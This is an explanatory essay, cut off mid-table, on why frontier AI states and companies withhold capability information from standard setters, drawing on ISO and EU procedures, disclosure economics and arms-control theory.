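# Why leading AI states and companies withhold technical information from standard setters, and how dual use makes it harder to share

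## What information does AI standard setting need, and who holds it?

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to measure, build or manage something. Standards specify, for example, the dimensions of screw threads and how laboratories measure lead in water. Standards bodies have recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI), and some governments now rely on these standards when they regulate it. However, standards bodies lack information about the most advanced systems. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, know in detail what their strongest models can do, and they keep much of that knowledge to themselves.

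A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable AI systems. A *frontier state* is a state whose companies or agencies build them, at present above all the United States and China. *Capability information* means facts about what an AI system can do, how somebody measured it, and how well the system's safeguards hold. Such information is awkward to share because the systems are *dual use*: they have civilian uses and also military or otherwise harmful ones. A model that finds flaws in software helps the maintainer who repairs them and the intruder who breaks in through them. (Export law uses the phrase more narrowly, for goods with both commercial and military applications.)

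### Who writes standards, and how

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, sorts standards by purpose: terminology, organisational management, measurement, product testing and performance, and the interfaces that let systems work together. Writing them requires very different amounts of technical information. A committee can agree on terminology without knowing anything about any particular model, but to set a performance limit it has to know how real models perform.

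The most established route for setting AI standards is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations made up of national bodies. Their joint AI subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42, had 39 participating members, 26 observers and 31 published standards in August 2024, by Fort's count.

ISO describes the procedure in six stages. The committee's members first hold a three-month vote on whether to take up a proposal. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five members must nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft, with its members acting as independent experts rather than national delegates. The committee comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus. Every ISO member body then receives the text for a three-month vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating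 members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the text passes a final two-month vote with the same thresholds, ISO publishes it. The three ballots take eight months, excluding drafting time. Fort notes that committees typically revise a standard only every five years.

The standard-setting procedure is open, which makes the information in a draft hard to keep secret. During the three-month vote on the draft, national bodies circulate the text as widely as they can among stakeholders. If a delegate proposes a number but cannot explain where it comes from, the other 38 participating members have little reason to accept it.

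The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also wants a role in AI standards. Fort reports complaints that its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies have left. Europe has its own bodies, CEN and CENELEC (together, CEN-CENELEC).

In the United States, the central public agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. The centre's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a new name, in line with President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), but the older abbreviation remains in use. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator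 himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. CAISI leads unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Its tasks also include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", so other countries' delegates have some reason to see it as a competitor as well as a source of expertise.

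### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A standard is not binding in itself, but it gains force when a buyer writes it into a contract or a legislature ties legal consequences to it. The European Union has the most developed legal route, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that covers certain legal requirements. They draft it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authorities, who must show that its product breaks the law. The company may still choose another way to comply with the law, at its own risk.

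The first standard to complete this process under the EU's AI Act was EN 18286, which covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The committee responsible had existed since June 2021. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. EU legislators still postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, and the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one reason.

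All of this concerns "high-risk" systems, which the EU defines largely by where people use them, for instance in hiring or law enforcement, and hardly at all by how powerful the underlying model is. The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission put off launching them to try a voluntary code of practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

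### Standards for the frontier

Formal standards work on frontier AI is very new. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a US standards committee, INCITS, invited participants to work on a framework for risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose systems, including help with cyberattacks and biological threats. That September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body would get technical information much more easily because its members own it, but outsiders would find it harder to judge the quality of the resulting standards.

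In a 2024 paper, Fort proposed a different kind of participant, the AI security institutes. These are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, and most were then called AI safety institutes. Fort argued that they combine technical staff with public authority and already work with one another across borders. She sketched three arrangements for their participation.

In one arrangement, the institutes of the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the EU, would write standards among themselves. Fort rated this quick and expert but weak in legitimacy, and thought it best for standards such as safety thresholds. A second arrangement would include China, perhaps through talks with the American institute alone, and would suit procedural matters such as incident response plans. In the third, which would suit shared terminology, the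 institutes would advise their national delegations at ISO/IEC, where nearly everyone has a voice and progress is slow. The smallest and friendliest group would thus write the standards that depend most on sensitive results, without China, a frontier state.

Fort acknowledged that the proposal would be hard to carry out, because most institutes had no mandate to write standards and too few people to do it. By late 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had moved some way towards the idea. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it set out plans to develop practices with industry that "could later inform formal technical standards", but said it did not want to impose requirements. Another difficulty is whether the institutes may share what they learn from testing.

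### From test methods to model weights

The table ranks the information a standard might draw on, from least to most sensitive, based roughly on how much a hostile reader could do with it on the day they received it.

| Information | What it consists of | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Tasks, scoring rules, tools and time allowed | Universities, institutes and developers; much of it public |
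| Aggregate results | Average scores across many tasks or several models | Developers, institutes, independent testers |
| Capability thresholds | The level at which a developer treats a model as dangerous, with the reasoning | Developers, who publish the outlines |
| Details of dangerous results | The particular attack or laboratory procedure a model produced | Developers and the few outsiders who ran the test |
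| Safeguard weaknesses | Inputs that get past a model's refusals or its monitors | Developers, institutes, outside researchers who find them |
| Access to the model | The ability to run it before release or with safeguards off | The developer, and institutes by agreement |
| Training methods and weights | The recipe, and the file of numbers that makes up the trained model | The developer alone, unless it releases them |

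States and companies already share some of the information at the top of the table. Singapore has proposed an ISO/IEC standard, 42119-8, on ways to test generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. CAISI released a draft guide to benchmark tests for public comment, although NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". On thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says more than a dozen leading firms have published frameworks for managing severe risks.

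The ranking has exceptions. A set of test questions about making a pathogen may itself reveal dangerous information, and any published question becomes less useful once developers train on it. *Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are an exception in the opposite direction. Outside testers can measure their capabilities and probe their safeguards without asking the developer for anything, though how the developer trained them may stay secret. CAISI has assessed two such models from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NIST.

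### A worked example: when does cyber capability call for extra safeguards?

Suppose a committee wants to decide how good a model must be at breaking into computers before its developer has to add safeguards, such as checks on who may use it. A clause might require the developer to apply the safeguards before release if the model completes more than half of a set list of intrusion tasks.

The drafters have to define the test before the "half" has a clear meaning. Take a model that succeeds at each task one time in ten. With a single try per task, it scores about 10 per cent. With twenty independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The committee must therefore specify the number of tries, which determines whether this model falls far below the limit or far above it. Extra tools and computing time can have a similar effect. So the drafters need to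 know how developers run their tests, and roughly how much effort a real attacker could put in.

To place the limit, drafters need results from several models, preferably including unreleased ones, and some evidence of the score at which models start to give attackers real help. That help has to be measured against what attackers can already do with search engines, older models and off-the-shelf hacking tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats this "baselining" problem as unresolved. Intelligence agencies and security firms probably know more than developers about what attackers already manage. Drafters also need a rough idea of how far each safeguard reduces a determined attacker's success, so that they don't require safeguards that don't work.

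Standard setters do not need the code of a working attack, the name of the vulnerable product or the exact wording that defeats a safeguard. They also do not need a model's weights or training recipe. They could even do without the names of the models if a trusted party vouched for the scores.

A committee without access to developers' private test results would have to guess where to set the threshold. Suppose public scores stop at 40 per cent, but one developer, whose unreleased model scores 75, has found that models above about 60 can carry out an intrusion from start to finish. Drafters who see only the public scores might choose 80, thinking this left a generous margin. The dangerous model would then be certified with no extra safeguards. If they chose 30 instead, current public models would already exceed the threshold. The safeguards would hinder defenders who use those models to find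 and repair flaws, and developers would learn to treat the standard as a formality. Because standards are usually revised every five years, either mistake could remain in place for several generations of models.

A committee that lacks technical information may reasonably write a process standard instead of guessing at a threshold. Under a process standard, each developer sets its own threshold and documents the reasons. EN 18286, which covers how a company manages quality, is one example. Writing such a standard requires almost no secret information, but it leaves the important decision, where to set the threshold, to the developer.

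Nobody has yet measured some of what standard drafters want to know, so more disclosure would not supply every missing number. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, urged NIST to stress how hard it is to specify the capabilities and risks of advanced general-purpose models in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a response to an outline for a standard on testing and evaluation. This position is partly self-interested, since companies seldom ask for tighter specifications of their own products, but the difficulty over baselines is real.

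### Writing a standard, checking compliance, warning of danger

Arguments about secrecy often conflate three purposes that require different information and different recipients. One is writing a standard, for which drafters need general facts about a class of models. The drafting process will spread these facts widely, but they can be averaged, stripped of names and some months old, which makes them less sensitive.

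*Checking compliance* concerns one model. To find out whether it crosses the cyber limit, an assessor has to run it or watch someone run it, and may have to attack its safeguards. That requires access near the bottom of the table, but only for a few people bound by confidentiality. The EU follows this pattern for high-risk systems. Under the AI Act as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers draw up technical documentation for national authorities and for "notified bodies", the organisations that certify products, but the committee that wrote the standard is not entitled to see it.

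*Warning of danger* has different requirements. If a developer discovers that its model can break into a widely used piece of software, the people who maintain that software need to know the exact flaw immediately, before the public does. A developer that tells them promptly may have good grounds for withholding the same details from a standards committee. Giving the committee averages does not replace this warning, because the software stays open to attack if the developer tells nobody about the flaw.

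## Why would a leading state or company withhold information that would help everyone?

Some capability information is dangerous in the wrong hands, which is one reason to withhold it. But states and companies also have reasons to withhold harmless facts, such as average test scores. The simplest is that whoever discloses the information bears the whole burden of doing so, even though everyone benefits from a better standard.

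### A holder that loses by sharing

Suppose ten states would each gain 2 units of benefit from a better standard. One of them has information that the drafters need, but would lose 5 units by sharing it, perhaps because its companies would lose part of their lead. If it shared the information, the ten states together would gain 20 and lose 5, leaving them 15 better off. But the state with the information would gain only 2 and lose 5, a net loss of 3, so it withholds the information.

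The other nine states gain 18 between them, so they could afford to pay the holder. Any total payment above 3 and below 18, split equally among the nine, leaves all ten states better off. If each of the nine paid half a unit, the holder would receive 4.5, and every state would finish 1.5 ahead. But each of the nine does best if the other eight pay and it does not. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists this problem, free-riding, among the incentives to examine in any scheme for governing AI.

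Reciprocity could replace payment, but two holders may not be enough. Imagine another state with a different piece of information, also worth 2 to everyone, whose holder would also lose 5 by sharing it. If the two states swap, each gains 4 from the two pieces but loses 5 by sharing its own, for a net loss of 1. If a third such holder joins, each gains 6 and loses 5, so all three come out ahead. On these numbers, a simple exchange between the United States and China would fail. It would work if each piece of information were worth more than 2.5 to each of them, or if each lost less than 4 by sharing.

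Cheating is a problem even with three holders. A holder that took the others' information and withheld its own would gain 4 instead of 1. The others could exclude it from later exchanges, but that threat works only on a holder that cares about the next several rounds, and revisions of a standard are years apart.

Lowering the cost of sharing may be easier. If supplying averages cost the holder 1, it would share them without any payment. How far the cost can fall depends on what it consists of, which differs between holders.

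### Commercial lead

The accounting paper *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. A lot of information about AI capabilities is proprietary in this sense, even when it includes no code or trained weights.

In the earlier example, an unreleased model scored 75 on a cyber test when the highest public score was 40. A rival that learns this score will know that such a jump is possible and may move staff onto the problem. If the developer also explains how it obtained the score, it may reveal tools and prompting methods that would improve the rival's own model.

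In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share …*, Thurnherr (2025) likewise points out that leaked evaluation results can steer competitors towards research they would not have thought promising. She adds that safety research tends to make AI systems more reliable, so a developer can't assume its results are commercially worthless. Her paper is about what the British and American institutes should share with their foreign counterparts, and she warns that companies may stop volunteering information to an institute that shares it too widely.

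Governments have a similar motive. A government that regards its developers as national assets will see their lost sales as its own loss. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that people were already citing national competitiveness as an argument against regulating AI, and suggested that this pressure might grow as the technology advanced.

Competition does not always favour secrecy, though. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) found that rival firms would commit to share information about their costs if they competed on quantity, and about demand if they competed on price. They would have to commit in advance, because a firm that has already seen its own figures may prefer to hide them. Neither case describes frontier AI developers well, since they compete largely on capability, so the finding gives only weak grounds for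 optimism that they would share information.

### Whose practice becomes the standard

States and companies may also withhold information because they are bargaining over which standard to adopt. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) draws on the "Battle of the Sexes", a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so. For example, two developers might test cyber capability differently, one allowing a model a single try per task and the other allowing twenty. Both would accept either method as the common standard rather than have none. But the developer whose method isn't chosen must rerun its tests, rewrite its policies and perhaps explain to the press why its model's score has changed, for example from 10 per cent to 88 per cent.

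The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states in international communications disputes were mostly disagreeing about which of several efficient deals to choose, not overlooking a deal that would have made them all better off. The outcome depended on their interests and relative power. No common regime emerged in radio broadcasting or satellite observation, where power was lopsided and states did not agree on principles. States did create rules for dividing up the radio spectrum, where none of them could settle the matter alone, and those rules changed as the balance of power shifted.

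A leading state or company may withhold information because sharing it can weaken its bargaining position. A developer that admits it could switch methods cheaply gives the others a reason to make it switch, and one that reveals a flaw in its own test strengthens the case for a rival's test. Some switching costs are real. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives the example of electrical plugs, where a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in many countries. But outsiders may find it hard to tell real costs from exaggerated ones.

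A company may also worry that if it gives detailed technical information to a committee full of its competitors, they will use it to write a requirement that the company fails. Büthe and Mattli describe a 1986 Japanese standard under which skis needed particular design features to earn a safety seal, and no foreign manufacturer's skis had those features. Japan's young ski industry had asked for the standard, and the official justification was that Japanese snow was different.

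Thomas Loya and John Boli argue that engineers on standards committees work together to find the best solution to a technical problem rather than compete. If so, they would have little reason to hide anything from one another. Büthe and Mattli dispute this view. They tested the competing accounts in 2001 and 2002 with a survey of standards managers and experts in five industries in the United States and four European countries, which drew 1,385 responses. Large majorities of both Americans and Europeans expected standard setting to become more international, but 93 per cent of the Europeans thought that it should, compared with 52 per cent of the Americans.

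Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap in influence between American and European companies to how their standards bodies are organised. European national bodies pass news of international proposals to their companies and arrive at meetings with one position. The many American bodies compete with one another, treat such news as a commercial asset and share it only with their members. A shared search for the best answer would not produce the gap, and neither would a contest of power, since the United States and Europe were about equally strong. If Büthe and Mattli are right, American companies lost influence abroad partly because American organisations withheld ordinary information from one another.

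The survey covered industries such as chemicals and steel, in which many firms know enough to help write a standard. Only a handful of firms know enough in frontier AI, so a developer that withholds its results has much more bargaining power than a steelmaker would.

### Blame and legal limits

Test results can also hurt the company that produced them. If criminals use a model in a serious attack, the victims' lawyers will want to know what the developer knew beforehand, and a result it sent to a standards committee may be easy to find. Disclosure can also bring bad publicity. A developer that tests thoroughly finds more problems than one that tests lightly, and if it alone publishes them, its models will look worse than its rivals'. Fear of liability can also encourage disclosure, because a company that knew of a danger and warned nobody may be in a worse position in court. That gives it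 a reason to alert the people who maintain vulnerable software, but little reason to give a standards committee its average test results.

Some companies would be willing to share information but face legal limits. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a company that put one into a draft that national bodies circulate widely would not be doing so. Contracts with customers or outside testers may also forbid disclosure. Competition authorities become suspicious when rivals exchange current information about prices, costs or release plans, even at a meeting about safety. Export controls may restrict what a company can tell foreign delegates.

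These limits can also serve as excuses. For instance, sharing old or averaged figures usually raises much less concern under competition law, so a company that cites that law to withhold even those figures may well have another motive.

### Does silence reveal bad news?

Economists have argued that people who hold information gain nothing by withholding it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six. The seller therefore does best to tell them everything.

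*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not falsify it. The buyer responds with extreme scepticism, assuming that anything the salesman hides is unfavourable.

Suppose ten AI developers each have a different safeguard rating from 1 to 10. Outsiders know this range but not which developer has which rating. If all ten are silent, outsiders assume the average, 5.5, so the developers rated 6 to 10 gain by publishing their ratings. The average among the remaining five is 3, so those rated 4 and 5 publish as well. The process continues until only the developer rated 1 is silent. Regulators would then need only a law against lying, not a disclosure law, as long as they assumed the worst about any developer that stayed silent.

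Grossman and Milgrom state that this result holds only if disclosure costs nothing, outsiders can check what the seller tells them, and outsiders know that the seller has the information.

Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, explains what happens when disclosure has a cost, using a model published by Verrecchia in 1983. Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, only the company knows it, and disclosing it costs 10. Companies worth less than some cut-off, *d*, stay silent, so investors value a silent company at the average for that group, *d*/2. A company exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way:

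*d* − 10 = *d*/2, which gives *d* = 20.

Every company worth less than 20, twice the cost of disclosure, therefore stays silent. If disclosure cost 50, every company would stay silent. Silence is still a bad sign in this model, but it no longer proves that a company has the lowest possible value.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) cites a later result of Verrecchia's that a firm's cut-off for disclosure is lower when its information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more. Measurements of AI capability are often rough, so a developer may lose little by withholding them.

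Silence is even harder to interpret when rivals are listening. Suijs also discusses a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which investors pay more for a company they believe is strong, but a competitor attacks its market if it believes the same thing. Suppose again that values run evenly from 0 to 100. The competitor attacks any company it believes to be worth 70 or more, an attack costs the company 50, and disclosure is free. One stable outcome is then as follows:

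| True value | What the company does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Stays silent | Investors value silent companies at 40, more than it is worth |
| 40 to 70 | Discloses | It gets its full value and provokes no attack |
| 70 to 90 | Stays silent | Disclosure would provoke an attack and leave it with less than 40 |
| Above 90 | Discloses | Even after an attack it has more than 40 left |

The silent companies are worth 40 on average, too little to provoke an attack, although a third of them are strong companies passing as weak ones. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome in Wagenhofer's model, but Suijs showed that it stops being stable if disclosure has any direct cost as well, however small.

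Investors, customers, regulators and rivals all read what a frontier developer publishes. If it publishes nothing about its cyber tests, its safeguards may have done badly, or its model may have done so well that rivals would want to know how. In the second case, the developer faces a commercial form of the disclosure dilemma, because it would benefit from revealing the result but be harmed by what rivals could learn from it. Silence can be a sign of quality in other industries too. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while restaurants with fairly good ratings did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones.

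Partial disclosure can mislead too. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable results. A committee that has time to study only three of a developer's twenty benchmark results should likewise expect the developer to present the three most favourable.

Standard setters would therefore be wrong to assume that a developer that withholds information always has something bad to hide. They can reasonably be suspicious when it withholds a fact that is easy to disclose, of little use to rivals and certainly known to the developer. Whether the developer ran any cyber test before release meets all three conditions, but the model's exact score does not.

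### Why leaders often share anyway

Companies still send experts to standards committees and pay their travel costs, mainly to influence the result. In Büthe and Mattli's survey, the great majority of firms on both sides of the Atlantic said that getting involved, and doing so early, was important to changing a proposed standard. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), their summary of their work in The Regulatory Review, attributes influence to early information and a single national voice rather than to a state's economic power, so even a frontier state cannot count on its size.

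Members who supply evidence have an advantage under ISO and IEC rules. Consensus means the absence of "sustained opposition", and opposition counts only if a member body gives technical reasons for it. Committees have overruled objections made without them. So a developer that thinks a cyber threshold of 30 is far too low, but will not let its national delegation show why, may well lose the argument. It also has to provide its evidence early, when its results are newest and most sensitive, because the procedures do not allow a committee to reopen settled questions unless members reject the draft.

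In the ten-state example, suppose that sharing would also make the holder's own practice the standard, and that this was worth another 4 to the holder. Its loss of 3 would become a gain of 1. Bargaining can thus encourage disclosure as well as secrecy. Developers will probably share selectively, explaining the methods they want others to adopt and saying less about results that count against them.

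Common rules also save money. Büthe and Mattli report that American and European regulators specify different crash-test dummies, so makers of cars and airbags have to run at least two sets of tests. Thurnherr expects a similar saving in AI if institutes share enough evidence to align their methods, because developers would face fewer conflicting demands. Agreement would also make it harder for developers to move to the country with the weakest rules, which should appeal to a leading state that wants strict rules.

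A leading state may also share information to reassure other countries. Thurnherr argues that as AI grows more capable, other countries may hold the states with frontier companies more responsible for preventing harm, and that openness would show those states took the responsibility seriously. Military uses make this harder because of the transparency–security trade-off, in which access sufficient to reassure other countries may also expose secrets they could exploit. Thurnherr argues that institutes would gain from sharing, but doesn't establish that they or the companies act on this reasoning.

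### Refusal or ignorance?

A developer may not share information because it doesn't have it. It can know that its model scored 75 on a test without knowing how much a model with that score would help a real attacker. Thurnherr points out that it takes extra resources to produce and share information that doesn't yet exist, and that an institute may not know which information to request.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it. Milgrom's finding that sellers will disclose everything depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If nobody can verify it, a developer with a bad test result can look the same as one that never ran the test.

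Withheld results and results that were never produced need different remedies. Payment, confidentiality or a legal duty may lead a developer to release a result it already has, but producing a new one requires money, staff and an agreed test method. A standards body can start to tell the two cases apart by asking which tests a developer ran, on which models and when, before it asks for any scores.

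Companies sometimes choose not to run a test, because nobody can sue them over a result they never obtained or demand that they publish it. If a standard requires developers to report dangerous results but not to look for them, the easiest way to comply is to test less. Drafters can avoid this by requiring the tests too.

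## How does dual use make states less willing to share?

Any valuable technology gives its owners commercial reasons for secrecy, and dual use adds a military reason, because whoever receives the information may be a future enemy. Suppose an American developer gives a standards committee detailed results on how well its model breaks into computers. The Chinese delegates would learn how to measure the danger, but they might also learn what American intelligence agencies can now do with such a model. The Chinese government would have the same worry about sharing its own developers' results.

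Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in arms control, where states want to check on one another without giving one another a military advantage. Nobody has tested their theories on AI standards, so applying them here means arguing by analogy.

### A model of arms control

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so, because inspectors checking compliance would learn too much. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

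Their model has two states, A and B, which bargain repeatedly over something they both want, such as territory. A worries that B will arm in secret. In each period, A either makes B an offer or ends the game by taking costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to pay for a secret attempt to arm. A always sees a successful attempt but may miss a failed one. Openness makes A more likely to notice a failed attempt. It may also help A in a later conflict, because inspectors see more than they came to check.

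In a deal without monitoring, B stays closed and A relies on its own spies and satellites. B promises not to arm, and A rewards it with better offers, which stop if A catches it cheating. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The table explains the symbols and gives each an invented value. (*G* is shorthand for a difference that Coe and Vaynman write out in full.)

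| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now | 0.9 |
| λ | The chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ | The chance that A detects a failed attempt without B's help | To be found |
| *S* | What the two sides together gain by having a deal | 2 |
| *G* | How much better off B is if newly armed than if caught and punished | 5 |
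| *k* | What one attempt costs B | 0.1 |

The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating, and the left-hand side is the reward it expects to lose. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds and everybody sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A detects it. With the example values, the right-hand side is 0.8 and the left-hand side is 0.36 + 1.44τ, so A must detect at least 31 per cent of failed attempts. If each attempt had a 40 per cent chance of success instead of 20, A would have to detect 91 per cent.

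Dual use makes this condition harder to meet. If civilian and military activities look alike, A will miss more cheating, which lowers τ. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons with a similar effect on the balance of power.

When A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B can open up to inspections. These must reveal enough to deter B from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the *transparency requirement*. But if they reveal too many of B's weaknesses, A will do better by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. The *security requirement* is that B's openness stays below the level where this happens.

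Some deals are impossible because state A needs more openness than state B can safely allow. Negotiating the details of inspections doesn't change this. A promise by A not to exploit what it learns doesn't help either, because B cannot enforce it.

The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else. With perfect monitoring, A would discover cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that inspections are free and that each state is a single decision-maker.

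### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq was still developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors needed to search his palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

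Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. They reasoned like the buyers in Grossman's example, who assume that a silent seller's box is empty. That inference fails when disclosure could harm whoever discloses, and for Saddam it could have been fatal. Fear of espionage may not have been his only motive, since captured Iraqi records suggest that he also came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions.

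Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. But factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies' supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown. Britain refused to be inspected, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it feared that if France found out, France would stop trusting Britain's guarantee to defend it. States may therefore hide weakness as well as strength, and a frontier AI state could have similar reasons to hide disappointing results.

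The best evidence comes from the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides then reached a deal.

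The comparison is useful because the inspections changed between the two rounds while the states and the weapons stayed the same. But the Soviet leadership also changed in 1985, and the new leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence, so the narrower inspections may not have been enough by themselves.

Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. This figure doesn't measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused, and they chose the cases themselves. Still, the internal documents they cite show officials in several countries weighing exactly the drawbacks and benefits that the theory describes.

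### From treaties to standards

Similarly, people drafting a standard need a minimum amount of detail, and the state or company that holds the information will tolerate only a limited amount of leakage. Suppose detail is measured on a scale from 0, where a developer tells the committee nothing about its cyber tests, to 1, where it tells the committee everything. The drafters might need at least 0.6 to set a sensible threshold, while the holder will accept leakage of up to 0.5.

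Suppose the drafters need 0.6 units of detail and the holder will accept a total loss of at most 0.5. If the holder loses 0.5 for each unit it shares, sharing 0.6 means a loss of 0.3, which it can accept. It could even share everything. If it loses 1.0 per unit, sharing 0.6 means a loss of 0.6, which is too much. It will then share at most 0.5, which is too little for the drafters to do their work. A deal becomes impossible once the loss per unit exceeds about 0.83 (0.5 ÷ 0.6).

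A standard that needs less detail can still work when leakage is much worse. A process standard, which leaves each developer to set its own threshold, might need a detail level of only 0.2, and the holder would supply that as long as the loss from leakage is no more than 2.5 per unit. This may be one reason process standards are easier to agree on than capability thresholds.

Some details reveal far more than others. The record of a successful attack, for instance, may expose a technique that intelligence agencies are using. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) distinguishes cases in which inspectors happen to see other secrets, which better procedures can prevent, from cases in which the fact they need is itself the secret. To let inspectors verify that its military bases don't hold a weapon, for example, a state has to reveal where the bases are, which gives its enemy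 a list of targets. If the drafters of a standard need to know how capable the strongest unreleased model is, and the government wants to hide that, no procedure can inform the drafters without revealing the secret.

### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, including many that states have successfully limited. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why states have limited some technologies and not others.

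*Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they are developed and deployed differently, and how quickly one could be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, outsiders need more information to be sure that nobody is cheating.

*Integration* is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. High integration makes each piece of information riskier to share, because a technology with many uses usually sits alongside other secrets. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones may also learn about the weak points of other military drones and a power system that the manufacturer hopes to sell.

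Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 episodes in all. The table shows at least one typical case from each category.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets after 1970: treaties with various forms of verification | Warships and aircraft: treaties that relied on national intelligence or limited inspections |
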